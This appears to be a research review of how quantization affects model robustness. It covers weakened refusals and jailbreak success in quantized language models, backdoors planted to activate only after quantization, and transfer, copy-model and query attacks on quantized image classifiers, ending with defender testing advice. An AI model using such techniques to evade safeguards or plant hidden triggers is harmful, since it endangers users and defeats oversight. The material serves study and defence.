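Kadadekar tested 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies were among these nine. Q4_K_M changed refusals by less than 3 points on every model, which agrees with Kaya's results. Many of the prompts were plain harmful requests, so the drops show weaker refusals in general rather than the transfer of attacks specifically.

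*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest comparison for an attack. It tested an attack that changes only how the model samples its words, which carried over to AWQ copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat and succeeded somewhat more often on them. The success rate was 29.8% on the original model, 39.1% on the 8-bit copy and 42.4% on the 4-bit copy.

Chen and colleagues also tested quantizers that retrain the model. One of them, LLM-QAT, raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 0.3% to 15.1% at 8 bits and 16.9% at 4 bits, even with harmless retraining data. The retraining probably caused most of the increase, since halving the number of bits made so little difference. Ten harmful training examples raised the 4-bit rate to 71%. As with the image classifiers, comparing an original with a retrained copy measures the effects of retraining as well as rounding.

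Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Smaller = Weaker?*, that quantized models are often more robust than the originals. They altered programming prompts by adding random capital letters, substituting synonyms, or translating them into German and back, then tested whether 12 models still wrote correct code. The quantized version lost less accuracy in 65 comparisons (51.6%) and the original in 54 (42.9%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The changes were random rather than optimized by an attacker, so the results are weak evidence about adversarial inputs.

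#### Counting refusals

The measured effect of quantization on refusals can depend on how refusals are counted. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models below 2 billion parameters on 520 harmful instructions. A detector that looks for typical refusal phrases showed refusals falling by 4.7 points at 4 bits. After calibration against two human annotators, the rise in harmful compliance was only 2.6 points, since some replies without a refusal phrase were useless rather than harmful.

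Abbas and colleagues also found that LLM.int8() can answer the same question differently depending on which other questions share its batch. Across six models, rearranging the batch changed 57% to 119% as many answers as quantization did. This happened even with the 16-bit path for outliers turned off, but stopped when activations stayed at 16 bits. It probably happens because batching slightly changes the order of the arithmetic, and rounding then enlarges some of the tiny differences that result. On a shared server, a borderline jailbreak might therefore work in one batch and fail in another.

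### "Jagged Robustness"

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested whether quantization affects all of a model's abilities and safeguards equally. It compared the 16-bit version of Qwen3-4B with INT8, AWQ and INT4 versions. On multiple-choice tests, general knowledge and alignment scores changed by similar amounts, with the largest losses at INT4. The changes were less even when the model wrote its own replies. The table gives the percentage of 300 replies that another language model placed in each category.

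| Benchmark | 16-bit | INT8 | AWQ | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptionBench: went along with deception | 42.7 | 47.0 | 45.3 | 53.7 |
| SORRY-Bench: fulfilled unsafe requests | 14.7 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 19.0 |
| InFoBench: followed instructions | 83.3 | 80.3 | 77.7 | 82.3 |
| WildChat: handled ordinary requests | 66.0 | 62.7 | 62.3 | 57.7 |

At INT4, the model followed explicit instructions almost as well as before but went along with deception 11 points more often. That increase is probably real, since it is about 2.7 times the sampling error for two groups of 300. The 4-point rise on SORRY-Bench could be chance, and compliance fell slightly under the other two quantizers. Agnihotri and colleagues nevertheless conclude that both safeguards degrade significantly. They acknowledge running the benchmarks without repeated seeds or confidence intervals.

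The smaller Qwen3-1.7B had a much larger rise in SORRY-Bench compliance, from 57% at 16 bits to 78% at INT4. Much of this rise may have occurred because the INT4 model could no longer write coherent text, including proper refusals. At INT4, 42% of its replies were repetitive enough to count as incoherent, compared with 3% at 16 bits, and its score on a programming test fell from 41% to 9%.

Agnihotri and colleagues also tested whether a single input could separate the full Qwen3-4B from its INT4 version, and found a modest effect. On 426 held-out requests, the INT4 version complied 8.2 percentage points more often than the original without the input and 13.6 points more often with it. The gap widened mostly because the original refused more often, while INT4 compliance rose by only 2 points. A keyword check gave a gap of 35 points, but it counted replies that only sounded compliant. They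 did not look for inputs that work only on the full model.

In *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested other open models with 7–8 billion parameters. For most of the harmful requests they tried, they found inputs that a model refuses at one precision but answers at another, even when both precisions use 16 bits. This does not show how often an attacker with no access to the target would find such an input.

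### Backdoors that quantization triggers

Rounding maps many sets of weights to the same quantized model. A published model can therefore behave well at full precision but badly once quantized. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with image classifiers. One tampered network classified 93% of CIFAR10 images correctly at 32 bits but only 10% at 8 bits, which is no better than guessing. The untampered network scored 94% at both precisions.

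Bitwidth alone does not determine whether a backdoor survives a different quantizer. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) tampered with two translation models so that 8-bit quantization made them swap "friend" and "foe". Neither model made these swaps at 16 bits. The table gives the percentage of such terms that each model swapped after quantization.

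| Model | 8-bit, as planned | NF4 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB | 84 | 46 | 5 |
| M2M100 | 86 | 5 | 6 |

NF4 and FP4 both use 4 bits but place their quantization levels differently. In NLLB, the backdoor kept 55% of its strength under NF4 and 6% under FP4. In M2M100, it almost vanished under both. Dardini and colleagues also list results for a format they call INT4. These match the FP4 results exactly for all four models tested, so the two settings may have used the same quantizer.

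A format that preserves refusals in an unmodified model may still trigger a backdoor in a model that an attacker has altered. Q4_K_M barely changed refusals in the studies by Kaya and Kadadekar, but *Mind the Gap* (2025) shows that an attacker can tamper with weights so that conversion to GGUF formats triggers bad behaviour.

### Testing the version that people use

A safety test of the full-precision model does not show that its quantized copies are safe. A copy may have a different average refusal rate, and even when the average stays the same, it may fail on different requests. Testing one 4-bit copy does not show that another is safe either. Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows and comparing every 4-bit version with its original on the same prompts. For LLM.int8(), the results of Abbas and colleagues suggest that the test should also use realistic batches.

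These comparisons all pair a model with its own copies. An attacker who does not know which model a device runs has the harder task of crafting an input on one language model that also works on a quantized version of another, separately trained one. No published study appears to measure how often this succeeds. Kaya's jailbreak prompts offer a hint, since they were ready-made and still worked on the 4-bit Llama 35% of the time. But the prompts have no known source model, so that figure does not show how much success an attacker loses by changing models and how much by changing precision.

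To separate the two, researchers would have to craft inputs on one model and test them on another at 16, 8 and 4 bits. They could also craft inputs on a 4-bit model to see whether this helps in attacking unfamiliar language models, as using the 2-bit ResNets did with unfamiliar image classifiers. Larger models also need testing, because none of the refusal studies described here used one with more than about 8 billion parameters.

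## What an attacker needs at each level of access

Most companies keep their model weights private. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, and 75.5% of them said that outsiders could not access their model. The argument that this secrecy does not protect a quantized model has four premises:

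1. The attacker can obtain a source model.
2. The attacker can craft harmful inputs on it.
3. Those inputs transfer to the hidden model.
4. The attacker can deliver them to the hidden model with the perturbation intact.

If one premise fails for an attacker, the argument fails for that attacker. The second premise is rarely in doubt, because the attacker can compute gradients on the source and avoid sources with masked gradients. Most transfer experiments test the third premise and assume the first and fourth, since the researchers own both models and feed image files directly into the target.

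### No contact with the target

The attacker is in the best position when the device runs a quantized copy of a public network. Costa and Pinto crafted AutoAttack inputs on full-precision networks, without querying the target, and these inputs reduced the accuracy of the 8-bit versions to 2–10%.

Unmodified public models are probably a minority. In a survey by Grosse and colleagues, only 7.7% of respondents said that their model was publicly available, while 48.1% said that they fine-tune a third party's model on their own data. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and sometimes the classes, before quantization. Costa and Pinto found near-perfect transfer without this fine-tuning, so an attacker who has only the base model should expect less. Tests by Bernhard and colleagues give a rough idea of how much less, because they included a 4-bit target trained separately on the same data, which still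 misclassified about three in four BIM inputs.

An attacker can also buy the product and examine that unit without access to the victim's. An attacker who can read the weights out of the chip's memory can use the attack Costa and Pinto describe, which converts the integer weights back to floating point, computes gradients on the result, and rounds the finished images to the device's input format. The converted copy has exactly the shipped weights and differs from the shipped model only in leaving the activations unrounded, so inputs crafted on it should transfer at least as well as inputs from the original full-precision network. If the chip blocks access to its memory, the attacker can still query the unit without anyone counting the queries.

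#### Choosing a source without testing the target

An attacker who knows only the target's task has to download or train source models, and cannot see which works best. Shrestha and Großmann propose a test that needs no access to the target. The attacker makes versions of one network at several precisions, crafts inputs on each version, tries them on all the versions and averages the results. In their experiments, the sources that did best in this test also did best against networks with more parameters and against a network of a different design. They report this pattern for all five of their attacks, with rare exceptions, such as under JSMA. They conclude that an attacker can use this test to estimate the overall success rate against an unknown target.

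Shrestha and Großmann's evidence is better for predicting the order of the sources than for predicting the success rate. They compared heat maps of the results and did not calculate a correlation. Each average covers seven precisions, including the source's own, where the attack is direct. All the networks for a given task also shared their training data and quantizer, and an attacker cannot assume that a target will share them.

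The ImageNet results of Yang, Lin and colleagues allow a small independent check. The table shows each source's average success, in percent, on versions of its own network and on versions of the other ResNet.

| Source | Own architecture | Other architecture |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit ResNet-18 | 91.9 | 79.2 |
| 2-bit ResNet-18 | 97.1 | 83.0 |
| 32-bit ResNet-34 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| 2-bit ResNet-34 | 95.6 | 93.5 |

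The test picks the right source both times, although with only two precisions per network this could easily happen by chance. It is less reliable at predicting success rates, which it gets nearly right for ResNet-34 but overestimates by 13 to 14 points for ResNet-18. The averages can also mislead an attacker whose target runs at full precision, because the 32-bit ResNet-18 was the better source against the 32-bit ResNet-34.

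An attacker has to repeat the test for each attack, because fully 1-bit models worked well as sources for universal perturbations but badly for BIM. Shrestha and Großmann regard the predictability as a vulnerability, but the manufacturer can run the same test and check the result on the real target.

### How realistic a candidate list is

On small devices, the hardware limits which quantizers the target could use. TensorFlow Lite Micro, for which Costa and Pinto built their networks, supports only 8 and 16 bits. According to *Breaking TinyML*, most accelerator chips for such devices, including Google's Coral Edge TPU, run only quantized networks. Bernhard and colleagues mention a typical microcontroller with at most 2 megabytes of flash storage. A network with a million weights takes 4 megabytes at 32 bits and 1 megabyte at 8 bits, so an attacker who knows the network is about that size can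 rule out full precision.

An attacker can often guess the architecture too, since many applications use a few popular designs, such as the ResNets. The weights are harder to guess. Baras and colleagues built their joint attack using ViT and DeiT, then tested it on the same two networks. If a company fine-tunes ViT before shipping it, the public ViT no longer has the same weights as the target. An attacker can optimize one input against all 15 combinations of five architectures and three quantizers, but can't cover every way of fine-tuning them.

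The usual term "grey-box" covers attackers with different capabilities. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) applies it both to an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters and to one who knows the parameters but not the training data. The second can compute the target's gradients, while the first has to rely on transfer.

How much the attacker's list of possible targets matters depends on the attack. An attacker who wants to cause wrong answers in an 8-bit model has little need to know which quantizer it uses, because strong adversarial inputs survive the rounding. QuantAttack barely transferred between two similar transformers, so an attacker whose list omits the target has no evidence that the attack will work.

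### Training a copy from the target's answers

In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) test an attacker who knows neither the weights nor the architecture but can query the device. The attacker has the device in hand for a while, bypasses its camera and feeds images into the chip through the digital interface. The only answer is the predicted label, which the attacker might read from an output pin that switches on when a doorbell detects a person. The attacker also knows that the model uses 8-bit integers and has unlabelled images of the right kind. The attack has four steps:

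1. Send 50,000 images to the 8-bit model and record the label it gives each one.
2. Fine-tune a larger public network, ResNet-50 or MobileNetV1, on these images and labels for ten passes.
3. Craft FGSM and PGD inputs on this full-precision copy, with a budget of 8/255.
4. Run the inputs on the target.

On CIFAR10, the copies agreed with the 8-bit target on about 83% of inputs. The table gives the targets' percentage accuracy, measured on 1,000 images per task. The full-precision rows are for unquantized versions of the same networks.

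| Target | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 8-bit | 85.3 | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| CIFAR10, full precision | 84.8 | 51.1 | 40.2 |
| Person detection, 8-bit | 86.1 | 73.4 | 75.7 |
| Person detection, full precision | 86.5 | 75.5 | 74.4 |

The queries are quick. Of three commercial boards, the fastest processed 50,000 images in half an hour and the slowest in 3.4 hours. The camera that the researchers connected to the boards delivers at most 30 frames a second, so 50,000 images take at least 28 minutes.

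#### What the queries add

The attack may depend less on querying the target than its design suggests. Huckelberry and colleagues drew their 50,000 queries from the CIFAR10 training set, which contains 50,000 images. A network that labels 85% of new images correctly normally does at least as well on its training images, so most of the target's answers probably matched labels that anyone can download with the dataset.

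An attacker could therefore train a source model on the published labels and skip the queries. Bernhard and colleagues generated their BIM inputs from a source trained in roughly this way, though their attacker also knew the architecture. Training a second ResNet-50 on the published labels and transferring inputs from it would show how much the queries help.

A manufacturer's own training images would be harder to get. Huckelberry and colleagues argue, plausibly, that someone attacking a doorbell could collect pictures from well-known person-detection datasets. But those pictures would differ from the target's training data, and this experiment did not test how much worse a copy trained on them would be. Querying the target would probably help more in that case, because the attacker would have no published labels for the manufacturer's classes.

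#### Why person detection held up better

The attack lowered the accuracy of the 8-bit person detector by only 10 to 13 points. One reason is that the detector has no other wrong classes nearby. Huckelberry and colleagues also point out that a yes-or-no answer gives the copy less information than a choice among ten classes.

Costa and Pinto's results count against the first explanation, because having two classes did not protect their person detector against an attacker with a good source model. AutoAttack inputs crafted on the full-precision detector cut the 8-bit version's accuracy from 91% to 2.2%, with far smaller changes to the image.

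A poor copy is a more likely cause. The copies of the person detector were right on 70–72% of images, while the target was right on about 86%. They agreed with the 8-bit target on 79–82% of inputs, compared with 83% for CIFAR10, but guessing produces more agreement when there are only two classes. If the classes are equally common, guessing agrees with the target half the time on person detection and a tenth of the time on CIFAR10. Agreement of 82% on person detection is therefore 64% of the way from guessing to a perfect copy, while 83% on CIFAR10 is 81% of the way.

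#### Whether the attack exploits quantized hardware

Huckelberry and colleagues state that their attack works because of weaknesses specific to quantized hardware, but their table does not support this. PGD left accuracies of 38.0% and 40.2% on CIFAR10, which are too close to tell apart with 1,000 images. On person detection, FGSM did slightly more harm to the 8-bit model and PGD did slightly more to the full-precision one.

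The claim depends on comparisons with other attacks. The new attack performed about the same at full precision and at 8 bits, but the attacks it was compared with got worse. One version of the Square attack took 82 points off a CIFAR10 model's accuracy at full precision, while no attack that reads the model's scores took off more than 20 points at 8 bits. The new attack therefore looks weak at full precision and strong at 8 bits. Gradient masking is enough to explain this change, because it hampers only the attacks that search on the quantized model itself.

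The comparison is also uneven. Huckelberry and colleagues took the other attacks' results from Costa and Pinto, whose CIFAR10 models scored 87.5% at 8 bits and 88.3% at full precision before any attack. The Square attack changed each value by about 0.01, a third of the limit for PGD. The comparison also leaves out Costa and Pinto's transferred AutoAttack inputs, which were far more effective than the new attack at 8 bits.

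An attacker who sees only the labels an 8-bit image classifier returns can train a full-precision copy and use it to seriously reduce the classifier's accuracy, at least when suitable training images are available. The attack does not require a hardware flaw.

### Querying the target for each image

An attacker with query access can also search on the target directly, without a source model. Costa and Pinto ran several such attacks on their 8-bit CIFAR10 network, and the table lists them with the two transfer attacks. GeoDA estimates the direction of the nearest decision boundary from labels alone. Distortion is the L2 length of the change, averaged over the images, except in the PGD row, where it is the maximum the budget allows. The query counts for the Square attack are derived from the running times in *Breaking TinyML*.

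| What the attacker has | Attack | Accuracy left (%) | Distortion | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-precision original | AutoAttack, transferred | 9.8 | 0.17 | None |
| Labels | PGD on a trained copy | 38.0 | 1.74 | 50,000 in total |
| Labels | Boundary Attack | 6.5 | 1.38 | Thousands per image |
| Labels | GeoDA | 13.0 | 2.08 | Thousands per image |
| Scores | Square, L2 version | 67.8 | 0.75 | About 2,000 per image |
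| Scores | Square, L∞ version | 82.3 | 0.36 | About 1,000 per image |

The original weights are far more useful to an attacker than query access to the target. An attacker who has them can lower the target's accuracy almost as much as the query-based Boundary Attack does, with an eighth of the distortion and without contacting the target.

Attackers who see scores did worse than attackers who see only labels because the attacks differed. Anyone who sees the scores also sees the label, and could run the Boundary Attack too. Costa and Pinto chose settings meant to push the full-precision network below chance accuracy, then reused them at 8 bits. The Square attack could change the image only by a limited amount, and masking made its search harder. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the target already gets wrong, so coarse rounding mainly increases the distortion it needs. At full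 precision, it needed a distortion with an L2 norm of only 0.19. Costa and Pinto did not try SPSA, which succeeded where ZOO failed on the low-precision networks of Bernhard and colleagues.

The label-only attacks had no effect on the person detector, even at full precision, where accuracy stayed at 91.3%. A fault in the setup seems a more likely cause than the one Huckelberry and colleagues suggest, which is that the simple boundary between two classes defeats such attacks. The detector gives any image of random noise one of its two labels, and the Boundary Attack can use that image as a starting point for every photograph of the other class. The attack should therefore have worked on many of those photographs.

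An attacker's best choice depends on how many images they need. Training a copy takes 50,000 queries, enough to run Square attacks directly on 25 to 50 images. A copy therefore makes more sense for fooling a device every day than for altering one photograph. NIST reports that recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so an attacker using them would have to target more images before a copy saved queries.

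### Delivering the input

Costa and Pinto delivered their inputs as digital data, as did Huckelberry and colleagues. An attacker can do the same with an online service that accepts uploaded images. To attack a device with its own camera, the attacker has to print the perturbation or attach it to an object. NIST notes that the perturbation must then survive changes in distance, angle and lighting, as well as the limits of the camera. The AutoAttack inputs changed each value by an average of 0.003, less than one step of an ordinary 8-bit image. A printer and a camera would almost certainly lose changes that small.

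An attacker who can bypass the victim's camera has little need for an adversarial input. To hide from a person detector, they could just send it a picture of an empty street. The injection in *Breaking TinyML* makes more sense on a unit the attacker owns, as a way to train a copy of the model. For the attack itself, Huckelberry and colleagues suggest a sticker that hides a car from a parking monitor, or a pattern on clothing, which would work against every unit with the same model. They tested neither. Each of their perturbations was made for a single image, and it is unknown whether a printed pattern crafted on one of their copies would fool the target.

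Patches and universal perturbations suit physical delivery better, because the attacker does not need to know the exact image in advance. Patches also transferred well across precisions on CIFAR10, but they are easy to see, so they suit settings where no person looks at the images.

#### Delivery through a shared batch

On a server, an attacker can affect other people's requests without altering them. Baras and colleagues found that if the server runs LLM.int8() and puts several customers' images into one batch, a single attacked image makes the whole batch take more resources to process. The attacker can be an ordinary customer whose request lands in the same batch as other customers' requests, but still has to craft an image that creates outliers in the server's model.

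NIST describes energy-latency attacks, its term for attacks that waste time or power, as requiring only black-box access. QuantAttack is an exception because it needs gradients and its inputs barely transfer. An attacker could try to find slow images by timing the server's replies, but even a direct attack slowed ViT by less than 2 milliseconds, which would be hard to detect over a network. Secret weights offer protection against this attack unless the server runs a public model that the attacker can identify.

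### What companies allow and attackers do

Grosse and colleagues asked their respondents how many queries an outsider could make. The answers cluster at the extremes:

| Queries allowed | Respondents (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5 |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | 15.6 |
| No answer | 19.1 |

Between 17% and 24% of these systems would allow the 50,000 queries used in *Breaking TinyML*. A limit of 100 queries would also block most direct attacks. Of the eleven query attacks in the overview that Grosse and colleagues use for comparison, only two work with fewer than 100 queries.

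The survey covers AI systems of all kinds, and its figures fit online services better than devices. A company can cut off a customer who sends too many requests to an online service, but it cannot easily limit someone who has bought a doorbell and disconnected it from the network. It is fair to assume that such an attacker can send unlimited queries.

Another 7.4% of respondents let outsiders submit inputs but not see the outputs. Query attacks need those outputs, so an attacker can only use transfer. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on transfer when the attacker knows neither the model nor its data. In most studies of quantized models, the attacker has at least the data.

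#### Evidence from real attacks

NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they require no inside knowledge and use interfaces open to ordinary users. Its examples of real evasion are much cruder than the attacks in the research literature. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, an American identity-checking service, recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks by people who wore masks or submitted deepfakes or pictures of someone else. A man later charged in a $2.5 million benefit fraud had used wigs.

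In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, for incidents caused by adversarial examples and found none. They then examined web pages that a commercial phishing detector could not classify with confidence. According to NIST, they identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such pages, and these relied on simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

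Later papers repeat the point without adding much evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on software that detects network intrusions, reports no concrete evidence of attackers using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this. It does add the practical reason that outsiders are not meant to query such systems at all.

An attacker can also search for adversarial inputs without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes and keeps the best one at each step. In an anti-phishing contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, the winning team evaded the detector with 320 queries, relying only on its knowledge of phishing. That is less than 1% of the queries used to train a copy in *Breaking TinyML*.

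Real systems also have defenses around the model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter, whose first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The filter combines several layers to reach a final verdict and delays it, so an attacker cannot easily tell what the neural network itself decided. A cheap sensor with one model and one output pin lacks these protections.

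The lack of known incidents is weak evidence that quantized devices are safe. A parking monitor that misses a car probably leaves no record that anyone would report to a database. Apruzzese and colleagues say only that they cannot yet prove that real attackers compute gradients.

The effort an attack takes is a better guide to the risk, since attackers usually choose the easiest method. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points out that researchers have carried out many "real-world" attacks without malice, and that it is often unclear who else would want to. A burglar can cover a camera instead of training a copy of its model. Training a copy is more worthwhile when one pattern works on millions of identical devices whose software is hard to update, because the attacker has to do it only once. Quantized models often run on devices of this kind,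 so if someone produces a printed pattern that works reliably, the risk will be greater than the record so far suggests.

### What a defender should test and disclose

NIST recommends testing defences against strong attacks that someone has adapted to them. For a quantized model, the same principle calls for tests at every level of access that a real attacker might have:

| Attacker | Test |
|---|---|
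| Has the public base model | Craft PGD and AutoAttack inputs on the base model and run them on the shipped version |
| Knows only the task | Craft inputs on several other architectures, including a low-precision one, and leave the shipped model out of the sources |
| Has a list of likely models | Craft inputs on every model on the list together |
| Can query the device | Run the Boundary Attack and SPSA, then train a copy and compare it with a source trained without queries |
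| Shares a server with other users | Measure time and memory for whole batches that contain one attacked input |

The perturbations should be large enough to survive the rounding of the image. An attack that stops at the source's decision boundary, such as DeepFool, makes the shipped model look safer than it is. For a device with a camera, at least one test should use printed patterns and the real camera, because a purely digital test doesn't measure whether an attacker can deliver the perturbation through the camera.

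A report of these tests should state the bitwidth, the quantizer, the source models and their training data, the perturbation budget, the number of queries and the accuracy without an attack. It should also state whether the model was retrained or fine-tuned between the base version and the shipped one. Differences in these details explain many of the apparent conflicts between published studies.

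Whether to name the base model is harder to decide. The name helps customers judge the risk, but it also tells an attacker which model to download. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge are still useful, since such attackers are more common. Keeping the name private is one such defence, which takes no effort and may hold off a casual attacker. A company can reasonably give the name to customers and independent testers and leave it out of public documents, provided it has already tested the device against someone who knows the name.
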